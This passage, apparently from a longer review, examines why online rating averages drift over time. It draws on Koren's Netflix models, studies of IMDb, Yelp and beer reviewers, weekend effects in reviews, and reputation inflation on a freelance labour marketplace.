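Late in the contest, another group in Koren's team noticed that taking into account how many films a user rated on the same day improved predictions. Koren added this to the baseline by grouping days by that number (1–6 films, 7–45, 46–308 and so on) and giving each film a separate adjustment for each group. The RMSE fell from 0.9555 to 0.9278, a bigger reduction than all the earlier time effects had produced together. This baseline was clearly more accurate than Cinematch, again without any information about individual tastes.

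Koren's explanation is that people who rate many films in one go are usually remembering films they saw long ago, and they remember some more readily than others. Suppose 100 people would give a film 5 stars and another 100 would give it 2. If all of them rated it after watching, its average would be 3.5. But if, years later, 80 of those who loved it and only 20 of those who disliked it remember it and rate it, the average is (80 × 5 + 20 × 2) / 100 = 4.4. For a notoriously bad film the effect is reversed, because the people who hated it are more likely to remember it.

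If Koren is right, this is a composition effect, and nobody's taste or standard has changed. Two observations support him. The number of films rated in a day improved predictions much more when he used it to adjust films than when he used it to adjust users, as one would expect if some films are natural favourites and others natural bad examples. Most of the benefit also disappeared in models that include the match between user and film, since these already estimate whether a user would love the film. Adding the number of films rated in a day reduced the RMSE by 0.0277 in the baseline model, but by only 0.0015 in one model that includes the match.

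Koren presents this as a hypothesis that Netflix might be able to check. The company might know how long ago each customer watched a film, and whether she rated it on her own initiative or in answer to a questionnaire. He argues that if the hypothesis holds, a recommender should treat the effect as noise and remove it when choosing films.

Selective memory could also explain some of the day effects. Someone who spends an evening rating her favourites will give a long run of high scores, which looks much like a good mood in the data.

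### Why discounting old ratings made predictions worse

Koren got the best predictions when old ratings kept their full weight, even though discounting them seems sensible if tastes and standards change. He tried many rates of discounting on two kinds of model, and the more slowly the weight of old ratings declined, the better the predictions were. *Time effects in recommendations* points out that recommender systems commonly discount old ratings or use only a person's most recent ones.

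Part of the reason is that people give few ratings and much of their taste persists. Suppose a user's 208 ratings are spread evenly over two years and an engineer halves their weight for every six months of age. The user's weighted average is then as noisy as a plain average of about 132 ratings. Discounting helps only if the old ratings are misleading enough to outweigh this loss.

Old ratings also contain information about films. If many people gave high scores to the same two war films in the same week of 2001, those films probably appeal to the same viewers. This is still useful in 2005, even if the people who rated them have lost interest in war films. An engineer who discounts their ratings loses evidence that would help predict everyone else's.

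Koren's other model, an item-based neighbourhood model, shows how to use old ratings without assuming that tastes stand still. It predicts a user's score for a film from her scores for related films, and has to learn from the data how closely each pair of films is related. Koren multiplied the influence of one rating on the prediction of another by

e^(−β_u · Δt),

where Δt is the time between the two ratings and β_u is a rate learned separately for each user. For someone whose tastes change quickly, a rating from 2001 has little influence on a prediction for 2005, but plenty on a prediction for another film she rated in 2001. During training, an error on an old rating counts as much as an error on a new one, so the model still learns from the old ratings which films belong together. This reduced its RMSE from 0.9002 to 0.8885.

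The finding may not apply to much longer records. The vast majority of users in the Netflix data gave their first rating in 2004 or later, so their oldest ratings were less than two years old. Koren also allows that dropping old data may be reasonable after an abrupt change. His results are about predicting star ratings. Developers who fit a reward to ratings have a different aim, so they can't assume the same treatment of old ratings is best.

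### How day effects improve predictions for other days

The success of day effects is puzzling at first, because many ratings in the test set came from days for which the model had no training ratings from the same user. A model can't estimate a user's day effect without ratings from that day, so Koren's model sets it to zero.

He explains that day effects help by cleaning the past data. Suppose a user rated five similar films on each of four ordinary days, and her ratings averaged 3.5 stars. On a fifth day, in an unusually generous mood, she rated 20 such films, and those ratings averaged 4.5. Her overall average is (20 × 3.5 + 20 × 4.5) / 40 = 4.0, half a star too high for an ordinary day. If the model can attribute the generosity to that one day, its estimate of her lasting leniency is closer to the average of the five daily averages, (4 × 3.5 + 4.5) / 5 = 3.7. It will then predict her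 ratings on ordinary future days better, even without day effects for those days.

The same correction improves the estimates for films. Without it, the 20 films she rated on her generous day would all look slightly better than they are, and she would seem to like those kinds of film more than she does.

Cleaning may not be the whole explanation, because Netflix chose at random which of each customer's last nine ratings to withhold. If a customer gave all nine on the same day, a contestant would typically have three of them to help predict the other six. The published RMSEs combine such days with days on which the user had no known ratings, so they don't show how much cleaning and same-day ratings each contributed. A recommender that has to predict tomorrow's ratings would benefit only from the cleaning.

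### The jump in early 2004

The average rating on Netflix rose suddenly in early 2004, from about 3.4 stars to more than 3.6. Koren considered three explanations:

- Netflix had begun to match people with films that suited them better, through improvements to Cinematch or to its website. Cinematch's suggestions led to 60% of rentals, so a better Cinematch could noticeably change what people watched.
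- People had started to give higher ratings in general, perhaps because Netflix had changed the wording attached to the stars.
- Newer customers were less discerning than the early ones.

The third explanation is a composition effect, in which the arrival of new customers raised the average score. Koren tested this directly and found that customers who were already rating films before 2003 also gave much higher scores from early 2004, so new customers can't be the main cause.

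To test the other two explanations, Koren fitted timeSVD++ with 50 factors and split its predictions into baseline and match. The match should rise if Netflix was choosing better films for each person, and the baseline should rise if people were rating more generously. The match began to rise in early 2004 and kept rising steadily, which supports the first explanation. The baseline made a smaller jump at the same time and then levelled off. Koren concluded that something besides better matching had shifted the rating scale, but he could not identify it. He had no record of the wording Netflix had used, so he could only guess that the labels had changed. Three years later Feuerverger and colleagues still described the cause of the rise as unknown.

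The baseline could have jumped without any change in people's standards. It also includes each film's general reputation, so it would rise if the website began steering customers towards films that nearly everyone likes. A new page that prompted people to rate old favourites could also raise it through selective memory, and the model Koren used for this analysis did not include how many films people rated in a day. A sudden change on the website seems a likelier trigger than hundreds of thousands of people independently relaxing their standards in the same few weeks, but we can't tell from the ratings alone which change it was.

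The jump in the average rating contributed little to the gains from modelling time. According to Feuerverger and colleagues, the average was 3.60 stars in the training data and 3.67 in the later, held-out ratings that contestants could see. Even if the static baseline had missed this entire difference in the quiz set, correcting it would have lowered the RMSE by only about 0.0025. The time effects in Koren's baseline lowered the RMSE by 0.0244, so most of that gain must have come from changes in particular users and films.

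### Why older films get higher ratings

Ratings on Netflix also rise with the age of the film. Koren measured age from the first rating a film received in the dataset, so *Casablanca* counted as new in 2000. He considered two possible explanations, that older films are better and that people choose them more carefully. Many people watch a new release because others are talking about it, whereas someone who rents an older film probably has a reason to expect to like it.

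Koren again split the predictions into baseline and match. The match rose steadily with a film's age, as expected if people choose older films more carefully. The baseline rose only for films between about 1,000 and 1,500 days old, which could be a side effect of the jump in 2004. The dataset was about 1,500 days old when the jump happened, so every rating of a film older than 1,500 days came after the jump, while ratings of newer films came from both before and after.

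To remove this side effect, Koren looked only at ratings of films at least 1,500 days old, which left about 44 million. Among these, the average rating and the match still rose with age, but the baseline did not. He concluded that the more likely explanation was that people choose older films more carefully. A film's average can therefore rise for years while its quality and everyone's standards stay the same, because the people who still seek it out are the ones most likely to enjoy it.

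*Deep Reinforcement Learning based Group Recommender System* (2021) found a similar pattern in data from MovieLens, a film recommendation site, where average ratings increased with years since a film's release. The paper did not separate baseline from match, so the increase could also arise because people have forgotten most of the bad films from earlier decades.

### MovieLens and half stars

In 2003, about a year before the jump at Netflix, MovieLens began letting users give half stars. It later replaced a drop-down menu with clickable stars. GroupLens' *MovieLens Datasets* reports that the researchers expected these redesigns to affect how people rated, but found that the distribution of ratings stayed consistent over 17 years.

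It makes sense that adding half stars would not change the average rating. Previously, a user who thought a film deserved 3.5 stars had to choose 3 or 4. If such users rounded up about as often as down, a 3.5 option would make individual ratings more precise without moving the average. Changing the wording from "superb" to "loved it", however, could push many people's scores in the same direction.

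A later change to MovieLens is closer to that case. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, record that a new version of the site removed the legend explaining what each number of stars meant, and that the broad trends in ratings did not change. This is some evidence against labels having a strong effect, but the site only removed an explanation and did not replace it with a more generous one.

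The steady averages on MovieLens also don't show that individual users kept the same standards. *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens* (2023) found that 49% of the users it examined entered all their ratings in a single day, and more than 85% finished within five days. They were mostly rating films from memory, often several within a few seconds. If new users arrive every year with similar standards and soon stop rating, the site's average will be stable however much their standards change later. Koren's model would not help much here either, because when all of a user's ratings come from one day, it cannot separate her day effect from her lasting leniency.

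## Reviewers followed over years, and changes in who reviews

A site's average rating can hide changes in individual users, so researchers need long records of the same people. Review sites have these records because keen reviewers often post from one account for years.

### IMDb reviewers and their earlier selves

Banerjee and Chua (2018), in *Tracing the Growth of IMDb Reviewers*, compared people with their earlier selves on the film site IMDb, where scores run from 1 to 10. They chose 100 of the most prolific reviewers of the site's 250 top-rated films and collected the first 100 reviews that each had posted. The faster half had written theirs in less than about ten months. The average scores were:

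| | Reviews 1–10 | Reviews 45–54 | Reviews 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster half | 7.20 | 6.84 | 6.94 |
| Slower half | 7.40 | 7.23 | 7.08 |
| Everyone | 7.30 | 7.04 | 7.01 |

The overall drop is 0.29 points, or about 0.13 stars on a five-star scale. Banerjee and Chua conclude that reviewers become more critical with experience, perhaps because newcomers to a community are afraid to stand out.

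The evidence for even this small drop is weak. The paper reports F = 2.62 and a p-value below 0.01, but with 100 people and three stages, that F gives a p-value of about 0.08. The comparison also doesn't account for which films people reviewed. New reviewers may start with their favourites and then move on to films they care less about, which would lower their average ratings even if their standards stayed the same.

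The five fastest reviewers posted all 100 reviews in under three weeks. Banerjee and Chua wonder whether they were spammers. If they were genuine, they were probably writing from memory, and they had little time to become more experienced viewers.

### Reviewers with expert badges

Many review sites give their most valued contributors badges, such as Yelp's "Elite" status. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, in *Reviewing Experts’ Restraint from Extremes and Its Impact on Service Providers*, tested whether these reviewers avoid extreme ratings. They measured how far each rating was from 3, the middle of the scale, so a 1 or a 5 counts as 2 and a 3 counts as 0.

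On Yelp, Elite members' ratings of 2,039 restaurants were 1.12 stars from the middle of the scale on average, while other people's ratings of the same restaurants were 1.43 stars from it. In about a million reviews by 13,280 Elite members, the average distance fell from 1.19 before each person's first badge to 1.10 afterward.

Future Elite members were therefore already much closer to the middle than ordinary reviewers. The gap between the two groups is 0.31 stars, but the same people moved by only 0.09. After adjusting for the date and for differences between restaurants or reviewers, the researchers estimated the two effects at 0.28 and 0.026. By these estimates, most of the difference between experts and everyone else comes from the kind of person who earns a badge, and change within a person accounts for less than a tenth of it.

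Two experiments tested whether writing reviews makes people's ratings more moderate. In one, 215 people rated either two or five restaurants they had visited, then read about a good or a bad restaurant visit and rated it. Those who had rated five restaurants gave the bad visit an average of 1.91 stars, compared with 1.66 from those who had rated two. They gave the good visit 4.13 stars, compared with 4.40, but this difference could be due to chance. Rating three extra restaurants is very different from reviewing for years, so the results may reflect a short-lived effect of comparing restaurants.

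The researchers argue that experienced reviewers give lower ratings because they consider more aspects of a visit. A diner who thinks only about food and service can easily find both perfect, but one who also considers the noise, the price and the parking will usually find a fault. In the second experiment, people who rated six aspects of a good meal before giving an overall score gave it 4.12 stars, while those who rated two gave it 4.36. On Yelp, however, the number of restaurant features mentioned in a review explained only about 16% of the change in individual reviewers' ratings, so there must be other causes.

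In the measurement equation, these reviewers have a smaller spread, c, so they are harsher towards good places and kinder towards bad ones. Elite members gave restaurants with a two-star average 0.40 stars more than other people did, but gave those with a 4.5-star average 0.13 stars less. Nguyen and colleagues found that experts were harsher only towards places with high ratings, which are the most common on these sites, whereas earlier studies had often described experts as harsher in general.

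### Experience as a personal clock

Another approach is to infer from the data when each person's ratings change. McAuley and Leskovec (2013), in *From Amateurs to Connoisseurs*, did this with 15 million ratings of beer, wine, food and films, covering at least ten years. They divided experience into five levels and trained a separate recommender for each, so that beginners and experts could differ in both leniency and taste. Users can stay at a level or move up, but never down, and some start at the top or stay at the bottom throughout.

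The algorithm estimates users' experience levels from their ratings, without any labels for who is experienced. It starts with a guess at the levels and fits the five recommenders. Then it goes through each user's ratings in order and finds the points at which moving up a level would make the predictions most accurate. It fits the recommenders again with the new levels, and repeats both steps until the levels stop changing.

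McAuley and Leskovec compared this personal clock with a shared one, in which the whole community moves to the next level on the same date. On a random sample of withheld ratings, the personal clock's mean squared error was on average 17% lower than that of a recommender that ignored time, and 13% lower than that of the shared clock. A 17% cut in mean squared error is about a 9% cut in its square root, RMSE.

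The advantage depended on learning when each person changed. When the researchers divided each user's history into five equal periods, the personal clock did no better than the shared one. On the beer site RateBeer, the errors were 0.461 and 0.463, compared with 0.394 when the model learned the timing. A model this flexible could also detect changes unrelated to experience, such as a new person taking over the account. McAuley and Leskovec describe "experience" as one interpretation of the levels.

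Experts and beginners differed by up to half a star on particular beers. Experts gave higher scores to almost all strong ales, and beginners gave higher scores to almost all lagers, but the average rating at the top experience level did not differ significantly from the average at the bottom. This looks more like a change in taste than a general change in leniency, and the site's average rating alone would not show it. Some of the gap may still reflect differences between people rather than changes in individual users, because users who join as experts count towards the top level without having been beginners on the site.

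Experts in this study also gave the best products higher scores than beginners did, and the worst products lower ones, the opposite of what Nguyen and colleagues found. The number of points on the scale can't fully explain the conflict, since the pattern was strong for Amazon films, which people rate out of five. More likely, the results differ because the two studies define experts differently. Yelp awards its badges partly for well-written reviews, whereas McAuley and Leskovec's algorithm assigns reviewers the levels that best predict their ratings. Its top level may therefore contain more people whose scores closely follow a product's reputation.

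### Date, time since joining and joining date

Even a perfect record of one person's ratings leaves a basic ambiguity. If she becomes stricter between 2015 and 2020, this may be because she has five more years of experience, or because everyone on the site became stricter over those years. Comparing her with people who joined later doesn't settle the matter, because newcomers may have different standards from the start. The three quantities are tied together:

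date = joining date + time since joining.

Any two of them fix the third, so a researcher can't change one while holding the other two constant. Suppose the records show that each person's ratings fall by 0.05 stars a year. They also show that people who joined a year later give 0.02 stars more than earlier members did after the same time on the site. All of these explanations fit:

| Assumption | Effect of each calendar year | Effect of each year since joining | Effect of joining a year later |
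|---|---|---|---|
| The site as a whole does not change | 0 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| Joining date makes no difference | +0.02 | −0.07 | 0 |
| Experience makes no difference | −0.05 | 0 | +0.07 |

In every row, the first two effects add up to −0.05, the change in one person's ratings over a year. The first and third add up to +0.02, the difference in ratings between people who joined a year apart. More data would make the estimates of these two sums more precise but would never separate the three effects.

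The problem applies only to steady trends. Researchers can recognise a sudden site-wide change because it affects old and new members in the same week, as the 2004 jump on Netflix did. They can also tell whether people change faster in their first year than in their fifth. But to measure a steady trend, they must assume something about at least one of the three effects.

Banerjee and Chua attribute the whole drop to experience, which assumes that the calendar has no effect. The table of IMDb scores gives this some support. Ratings fell by 0.26 points in the faster half and 0.32 in the slower half, which took much longer. If a steady trend across the site had caused the drop, the slower reviewers' ratings should have fallen much further. This is only a rough check, because each half has 50 people.

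Nguyen and colleagues adjust for a steady trend over time and look for an extra change after the first badge. This comparison is possible because people get their first badge in different years. But if experience makes people more moderate at a steady rate, the adjustment for time will remove much of the effect that the researchers want to measure, so their estimate of 0.026 stars could be too low.

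Each of McAuley and Leskovec's models uses either a personal clock or a shared one, but not both. Their results therefore show which clock predicts ratings better on its own, but not how much of the change linked to one would remain after allowing for the other.

### How an average can rise when everyone becomes harsher

The people who write reviews can change much faster than any one person's standard. Imagine a beer site with two kinds of reviewer, connoisseurs and casual drinkers. Between one year and the next, every reviewer becomes harsher by 0.1 stars, while an advertising campaign brings in many more casual drinkers:

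| | Connoisseurs' average | Casual drinkers' average | Share of ratings from casual drinkers | Site average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 20% | 3.3 |
| Year 2 | 2.9 | 4.4 | 60% | 3.8 |

The average rises by half a star. The change in standards lowers it by 0.1 stars, but the casual drinkers' share grows by 40 percentage points, and they give 1.5 stars more than connoisseurs, which adds 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 stars. If their share had grown by only seven percentage points, that would still have been enough to offset the change in standards.

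Real reviewers differ a great deal. In *Aggregation of Consumer Ratings*, Dai, Jin and colleagues (2012) studied 134,730 Yelp reviews of restaurants in Seattle. The restaurant's identity explained 21% of the variation in ratings, and adding the reviewer's identity raised this to almost 36%.

Following the same people avoids the problem in the table, but people who stay for years may differ from those who leave. McAuley and Leskovec found that reviewers who later abandoned a site had moved up the experience levels more slowly, and that the difference was visible after their first few reviews. Banerjee and Chua sampled only people who wrote at least 100 reviews. Changes in these people's standards may be a poor guide to changes among the much larger number who post a few reviews and stop.

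### Early buyers and later buyers

A single product also attracts different people over time. In a 2008 study of Amazon book reviews, Li and Hitt found that ratings tended to fall after a book's release. As Dai and colleagues describe it, their explanation is that enthusiasts buy first. For example, a novelist's fans buy her new book the week it comes out and give it five stars. A year later, people who had only heard of the book are reading it, and they give it three or four.

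Koren found the opposite for Netflix films, whose ratings rise as the films age, probably because people choose older films more carefully. The two findings are compatible, because the direction of the drift depends on whether later raters are better or worse suited to the product than earlier ones.

Studies also need to separate the effect of time since release from that of the number of reviews already posted. *Sequential and Temporal Dynamics of Online Opinion* (Godes and Silva, 2012) examined both for books. Ratings appeared to fall as a book got older, but they rose with age after adjusting for the calendar date. This could happen if reviewers in general were becoming more critical. For example, if every reviewer became harsher by 0.10 stars a year, while a better match between the typical book and its readers raised its ratings by 0.04 stars a year, the book's ratings would fall by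 0.06 stars a year.

The order of reviews had a separate effect. Each rating was on average lower than the one before it, even after adjusting for time, the book and the reviewer. Because of the adjustment for the reviewer, the decline can't come simply from generally harsh people arriving late, but late readers could still be a worse match for that particular book. One possible reason is that shoppers faced with hundreds of reviews find it harder to pick out those by people who share their tastes, and so buy more books that disappoint them.

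Books have the same problem with dates as reviewers, because the date of a rating equals the book's publication date plus its age when rated. A steady change in how people judge a book as it ages can look like a steady change in the whole site, unless the researcher assumes something about books published in different years.

### Who posts, and on which days

An average rating also depends on which customers choose to post. In 2012, Moe and Schweidel modelled the decision to post and the score as linked, and found that the ratings already on the page affected who added another. *The Weekend Effect in Online Reviews* (Bayerl, Schoenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that their study also found frequent reviewers to be more negative, while occasional ones tended to follow earlier opinions. A site's average could therefore fall as its most active members contribute a larger share of the ratings,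 even if no one becomes harsher.

Bayerl's team looked for changes in the mix of reviewers over the course of the week. They compared weekday and weekend ratings in nearly 400 million reviews from 33 platforms, including Amazon, Yelp and the employer-review site Glassdoor. Weekend ratings were 0.04 stars lower on average, and lower on 26 of the 33 platforms, even though people tend to be happier at weekends.

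Weekend ratings were still lower on most platforms when the researchers compared reviews of the same product or business, so people aren't just reviewing worse things at weekends. Crowded restaurants can't explain the difference either, because it also appears for products and employers. On a site for legal advice, the researchers knew the day of both the consultation and the review. Weekend consultations got the same ratings as weekday ones, but reviews written at weekends gave lower ratings.

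German public holidays provided a natural experiment. Reformation Day, 31 October, is a holiday in mainly Protestant states, and All Saints' Day, 1 November, is a holiday in mainly Catholic ones. On each date, employer ratings were about 0.24 stars lower in the states that had the day off. Something about having a day off, not just a weekend, seems to lower the ratings people post.

Bayerl and colleagues think ratings are lower at weekends mainly because different people write on free days. On the platforms where they could follow accounts, 64% of reviewers had posted only on weekdays, 17% only at weekends and 19% on both. Weekend-only reviewers gave ratings 0.053 points lower than weekday-only reviewers, while people who posted on both gave ratings only 0.027 points lower at weekends than on weekdays.

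These figures support a smaller role for differences between people than they seem to. Weekend-only and weekday-only reviewers differ both in who they are and in when they write. If writing at the weekend lowers anyone's rating by 0.027 points, differences between people explain only about half of the 0.053-point gap between the groups (0.026 points). The averages also combine platforms with very different results. On the German employer-review site kununu, the gap was 0.35 points. On Yelp it was 0.04, slightly less than the 0.05 by which the same people's ratings changed between weekdays and weekends.

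Other evidence also suggests that the groups differ. In three categories of Amazon products, weekend-only reviewers used slightly fewer words about friends, family and other people, and slightly more words about sadness. Weekend-only reviewers on Yelp and the Chinese review site Dianping had fewer friends on those sites. People who posted on both weekdays and weekends mentioned other people equally often on each. But many accounts contain only one or two reviews, so a "weekend reviewer" may just be someone who happened to post once on a Saturday.

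A weekly cycle like this averages out over a year, so it can't produce a long-term trend by itself, but it can cause a sudden shift if a company changes the day it asks for reviews. In further studies, two of which randomised the timing, Bayerl and colleagues found that requests sent at weekends brought in more negative reviews. A shop that moved its reminder emails from Tuesday to Saturday could see its average fall and wrongly conclude that its products had become worse.

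### Separating strict reviewers from changing restaurants on Yelp

Dai and colleagues tried to handle several of these causes in one model. Yelp shows the plain average of all ratings, so a restaurant that got two stars for a year and then four stars for a year gets the same score as one that went from four to two. The researchers wanted an average that reflected a restaurant's current quality, adjusted for who had reviewed it. Their data covered 4,101 restaurants and 18,778 reviewers between October 2004 and February 2010.

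The model assumes that a reviewer has a meal, forms an impression of the restaurant's quality, and then chooses a rating:

rating = (1 − ρ) · (θ + s) + ρ · E.

Here s is her impression, which is the restaurant's true quality plus noise, and θ is her leniency. E is the best estimate of quality she could make from her own meal and everyone's earlier ratings. ρ measures conformity. If ρ is positive, she moves her rating towards the general view, and if it is negative, she exaggerates her disagreement.

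Suppose a reviewer of average leniency (θ = 0) has a three-star meal at a restaurant where E is 3.8. The researchers estimated ρ at 0.01 for Elite members and −0.12 for others. An Elite member would then give 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 3.8 = 3.01, and a non-Elite reviewer would give 1.12 × 3 − 0.12 × 3.8 = 2.90. The model treats ratings as if they could take any value, although Yelp accepts only whole stars.

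The estimates depend on what is assumed about how carefully people read earlier reviews. The main model assumes that reviewers work out what each earlier rating implies about the restaurant, allowing for who wrote it. When the researchers instead assumed that reviewers look only at the average rating, the estimate for ordinary reviewers moved from −0.12 to −0.01. The main model fitted the data better, but conformity had little effect on the final averages under either assumption.

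In the model, a reviewer's leniency depends on the year and on Yelp data about her, such as how many reviews she has written and how varied her restaurants are. Reviewers who had tried a wider variety of restaurants were stricter. The model doesn't estimate a separate changing standard for each reviewer, so it can't detect one reviewer drifting away from others with a similar history.

Restaurant quality can move up or down at random every quarter, and the typical quarterly change was about 0.13 stars. Changes in opposite directions partly cancel, so the typical change over a year is about √4 × 0.13 = 0.26 stars. The paper gives roughly half a star because it adds the four quarterly changes together.

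If quality changes, newer reviews should count for more. But a single rating is noisy, by about 0.95 stars, so the adjusted average can't rely on only the latest few. For a restaurant with one review a month, which is typical in these data, the quarterly figures imply that a year-old review should count about 40% as much as a new one. Koren got his best predictions by giving old ratings their full weight, but he was working with films, which don't change after release the way a restaurant can when its chef leaves.

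A steady decline is the hardest part of the problem. A typical restaurant's ratings fell with its age, measured from its first review, even after the researchers adjusted for the calendar year. This differs from Godes and Silva's finding for books, perhaps because restaurants, unlike books, can get worse. The adjustment is also less reliable than it sounds, because a restaurant's age and the calendar date advance together, and the model already gives each restaurant its own starting quality. The model separates the effects of age and date by assuming that Seattle's reviewers as a whole become stricter or more lenient only at the turn of the year. Any steady decline within a year therefore counts as an effect of the restaurant's age.

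Dai and colleagues could not tell whether this decline came from harsher reviewers or worse restaurants, so they calculated the adjusted average both ways. The table gives the share of restaurants whose plain average differed from the adjusted one at the end of the data:

| Assumed cause of the decline | Differ by more than 0.15 stars | Differ by more than 0.25 stars |
|---|---|---|
| Later reviewers are harsher | 41% | 19% |
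| Restaurants get worse | 19% | 5% |

The choice also affects the direction of the correction. If later reviewers are harsher, the plain average is more often too low, because it includes their strict ratings without adjustment. If restaurants get worse, it is more often too high, because it still includes ratings from when they were better. Both are probably happening, which would put the result somewhere in between.

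The researchers also tested the adjusted average on simulated restaurants, where they knew the true quality. In one simulation, its typical error settled between 0.2 and 0.4 stars, while the plain average's error kept growing and could reach a full star after 60 reviews. This shows how far off a plain average can be when quality changes, but it doesn't confirm that the model is right about Seattle, because the simulated reviewers behaved exactly as the model assumes.

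Ratings from repeat visits would help distinguish the two causes. If the same diners returned after three years and rated the restaurant lower, but rated other places as before, a decline in the restaurant would be the more likely explanation. Yelp displays only one review per person for each restaurant, so the data don't contain both ratings.

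## Public scores compared with private and written feedback

When each customer rates a business only once, as on Yelp, a second measure of the same customer's opinion can help show whether standards have changed. If a guest gives an apartment five stars but privately tells the platform that she would never go back, the stars overstate her satisfaction. If these contradictions become more common over the years, public scores are probably rising faster than satisfaction.

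Filippas and colleagues applied this idea to a large online labour market, where employers hire people for remote work such as programming, graphic design and data entry. They compared public scores with employers' private answers and written comments.

### How much marketplace scores rose

When a contract on this marketplace ends, the employer scores the worker from 1 to 5 on six aspects. Skills and quality of work each count for 20% of the overall score, while availability, keeping to schedule, communication and cooperation each count for 15%. A worker who gets 4 for communication and 5 for everything else therefore scores 4.85 overall.

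The average score in May 2016 was also 4.85. It had been 3.74 at the beginning of 2007, and almost half of the rise (0.53 stars) came in 2007 alone. The share of contracts with a perfect score grew from 33% to 85%. The chance that two randomly chosen contracts both had perfect scores therefore rose from about 11% to 72%, so scores no longer distinguished most contracts from each other.

The rise took longer than some accounts suggest. Filippas and colleagues write in the introduction to their December 2020 draft that the growth in perfect scores took six years, and Janssen and Ribar repeat this, but the graph in the draft runs from 2007 to 2016. INFORMS's *Five-Star Rating?* (2022), the publisher's announcement of the final paper, describes data covering more than ten years.

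Filippas and colleagues also obtained average scores from a rival labour market, a home-sharing site, a site where people rent out a durable item, and a marketplace for local services. Scores rose on all four, by a few tenths of a star at most. The services marketplace assigns customers a nearby provider, so customers getting better at choosing can't explain the rise there. But the researchers had only public scores for these sites, so they couldn't tell whether customers had also become more satisfied.

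### Using a second measure to estimate inflation

Scores can rise for good reasons. Workers may gain experience, weak ones may leave, prices may fall, or the platform may match people better. Filippas and colleagues did not try to measure all these improvements. They looked instead for another sign of satisfaction that was under less pressure to rise, and used it in three steps:

1. In an early period, calculate the average number of stars that went with each value of the second measure.
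2. In a later period, use those averages to predict the stars that raters would have given under the early standard.
3. Subtract the average prediction from the actual average. The gap is the estimate of reputation inflation.

Suppose that in the early period 70% of employers would hire the worker again and give 4.6 stars on average, while the other 30% would not and give 2.0. The average is 0.7 × 4.6 + 0.3 × 2.0 = 3.82. Years later, 80% would hire the worker again, and the average has risen to 4.50. If each group still gave the same stars as before, the average would be 0.8 × 4.6 + 0.2 × 2.0 = 4.08. Of the 0.68-star rise, 0.26 therefore comes from greater satisfaction and 0.42 from inflation.

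Let s′ be the later stars, a the second measure and ŝ(a) the prediction. Then

estimated inflation = average of [s′ − ŝ(a)] = true inflation − average of e,

where e is the prediction error, or the predicted stars minus those that the early standard would really have produced. The estimate is correct if e averages zero. If e averages more than zero, true inflation is higher than the estimate. This would happen if people's private answers also became more generous, because the predictions would then be too high. Filippas and colleagues therefore require that e should not be negative on average.

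They also make the demanding assumption that satisfaction and the second measure have a one-to-one relationship, so that people with different levels of satisfaction never give the same answer. In the example, suppose that in the early period half of the employers who would rehire were delighted and gave 5 stars, while the other half were content and gave 4.2. Workers then improve, and three quarters of those who would rehire are delighted. Under the early standard this group would now average 4.8 stars, but the method still predicts 4.6. The correct prediction for all employers is 0.8 × 4.8 + 0.2 × 2.0 = 4.24, so true inflation is 0.26 stars instead of 0.42.

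Filippas and colleagues assume that this is not a problem on their marketplace, because happier employers give higher values on both measures. But even if they do, a coarse or noisy second measure will miss some real improvement, which the method will count as inflation.

### Private answers about the same contracts

The marketplace began asking employers for a private opinion and told them that it would not share the answer with workers or other employers. At first it asked whether they would hire the worker again for a similar project. Many employers who would not do so still gave high public scores:

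| Would you hire this worker again? | Share of employers | Of these, gave more than 4.75 stars in public |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely yes | 65.7% | 95.7% |
| Probably yes | 19.4% | 71.3% |
| Probably not | 8.3% | 34.3% |
| Definitely not | 6.6% | 15.7% |

Among employers who would definitely not rehire a worker, 28.4% gave that worker a public score of 4 stars or more. (The draft also describes this group as giving more than 4 stars, but its graph shows about 24% doing so.) Almost no employers gave bad public scores to a worker they privately liked.

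The table probably understates how much criticism stays private. *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), an earlier draft of the same research, found that employers with a bad private opinion of a worker were far more likely to give no public feedback. It also cites a survey in which 20% of employers had felt pressure to leave more positive public feedback. The marketplace reveals both sides' ratings at the same time, so a worker can't retaliate with a bad score, but can still email the employer beforehand to ask for a good one. Filippas and colleagues attribute the difference between public and private opinions to reflected cost, the part of the harm from a bad rating that comes back to the rater.

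A gap between public and private feedback at one point in time doesn't explain why public scores rose, because if employers had always been this polite in public, scores would have been high from the start. In June 2014, the marketplace replaced the private rehiring question with a scale from 0 to 10 for how likely employers were to recommend the worker. Over the next nine months, the average private score fell, while the average public score from the same employers for the same contracts rose slightly.

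Filippas and colleagues expressed the public and private averages as percentage changes from their starting values, and by the end the two had moved 3.5 percentage points apart. The size of this gap means little, because it depends on how the scales are numbered. If the marketplace relabelled its stars from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, a 1% rise in an average of 4.8 would become a rise of about 1.3%, with no change in anyone's opinion. The fact that the public average rose while the private one fell is better evidence, because relabelling can't turn a fall into a rise. The lack of room at the top of the public scale can't explain the opposite directions either, because it could stop public scores from rising but wouldn't push them up.

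Employers might have become harsher in private rather than more lenient in public, or might have started using the private question for criticism they once made openly. Filippas and colleagues report checks that count against both explanations. A change in who was hiring is harder to dismiss. If newer employers were more tactful in public than older ones, the public and private averages would move apart even if no individual employer changed. That would still be reputation inflation, but as a composition effect rather than rating drift. Filippas and colleagues make this less likely by reporting that changes in the mix of employers, workers and jobs do not explain the long rise in public scores.

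### Predicting stars from written comments

The private scores cover too short a period to explain a rise that began in 2007. Employers had left written comments throughout, so Filippas and colleagues used these for the longer comparison. They expected employers to feel less pressure to be positive in comments than in star ratings. A worker can complain about a missing star more easily than about a lukewarm tone. The marketplace also doesn't average comments or display them as prominently as scores, so a negative comment does less damage to a worker's prospects than a low score.

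The researchers trained a model to predict stars from comments written in a short period early in the data. The model counts words and phrases of up to three words, gives more weight to rarer ones, and learns which tend to go with high or low scores. They then applied it to comments from all other years. For example, if "excellent" usually came with 4.5 stars in the early period, the model treats it as a sign of about 4.5 stars in 2016 too.

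The actual average rose from 3.96 to 4.86 stars by the beginning of 2016, while the average prediction reached only 4.25. These are quarterly averages, which may be why the starting figure of 3.96 is higher than the 3.74 of early 2007, a year of rapid change. Employers' comments became more positive, but this accounts for only 0.29 of the 0.90-star rise. The remaining 0.61 stars, about two thirds of the rise, is the estimated inflation.

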